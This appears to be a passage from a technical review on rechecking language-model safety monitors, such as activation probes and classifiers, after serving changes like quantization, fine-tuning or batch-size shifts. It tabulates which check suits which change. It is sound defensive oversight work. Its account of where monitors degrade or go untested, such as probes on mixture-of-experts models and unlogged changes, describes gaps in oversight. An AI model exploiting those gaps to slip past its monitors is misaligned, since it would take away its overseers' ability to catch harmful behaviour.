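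The guarantees also depend on assumptions that real streams may violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that one type of sequential detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecast data, at every threshold tested. The study recommends running the finished detector on clean data first and counting its alarms. This seems wise for chatbot traffic, which changes with the time of day and day of the week.

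Researchers have tried parts of this approach on language-model monitors. Schirmer and colleagues compared simple thresholds with sequential tests on Llama Guard's scores, but those tests ran within a single conversation and did not track the monitor over time. Li tracked graders over time. Nobody appears to have published a test for harmful shifts on an activation probe before and after a serving change.

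### Which change needs which check

The amount of checking should depend on what changed and on what the monitor reads. Khatri's results suggest that a probe that reads the prompts of a dense model needs very little checking when only the batch size changes. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and doing quick spot checks after quantization.

| Change | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
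| Batch size, probe on the prompt, dense model | Look for non-finite values | About 1 verdict in 1,300 flipped |
| Batch size, monitor on generated text | Compare verdicts case by case on fresh answers | Changed tokens cause most flips |
| GPU, kernels or engine | Replay stored and fresh answers; compare captured activations with a reference engine | The text often changes, and software can capture the wrong vector |
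| Any numerical change to a mixture-of-experts model | Replay stored prompts as well as answers | Tokens can go to different experts, and nobody has tested probes |
| Quantized weights | Measure the FPR at the old threshold; spot-check the ranking; test refusals and honesty | AUROC mostly survives, but the alarm rate is unmeasured and behaviour can change |
| Quantized KV cache | Run the same checks on a larger sample | Refusals can collapse, and nobody has tested probes |
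| Temperature or answer length | Measure the FPR on fresh answers and reset the threshold | Both can change the scores without a change in honesty |
| Tokenizer or prompt template | Confirm which tokens the probe reads; measure ranking and FPR; retrain if the ranking has suffered | A new threshold can't repair the ranking |
| Fine-tuning or a new adapter | Recheck every monitor; realign first, then retrain those that stay stale | Between 43% and 54% of probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC |
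| Any change, anomaly detector | Measure the FPR on trusted conversations run through the new stack; refit if it has moved | Small shifts can add up over many directions |

These checks assume that the operator knows about the change. When nobody has announced or logged one, replaying a few hundred fixed conversations around the clock, as in Li's method, could still reveal a large shift in the scores. That is far too few conversations to measure an FPR of 0.1%, so staff would use them to decide when to run the larger test.
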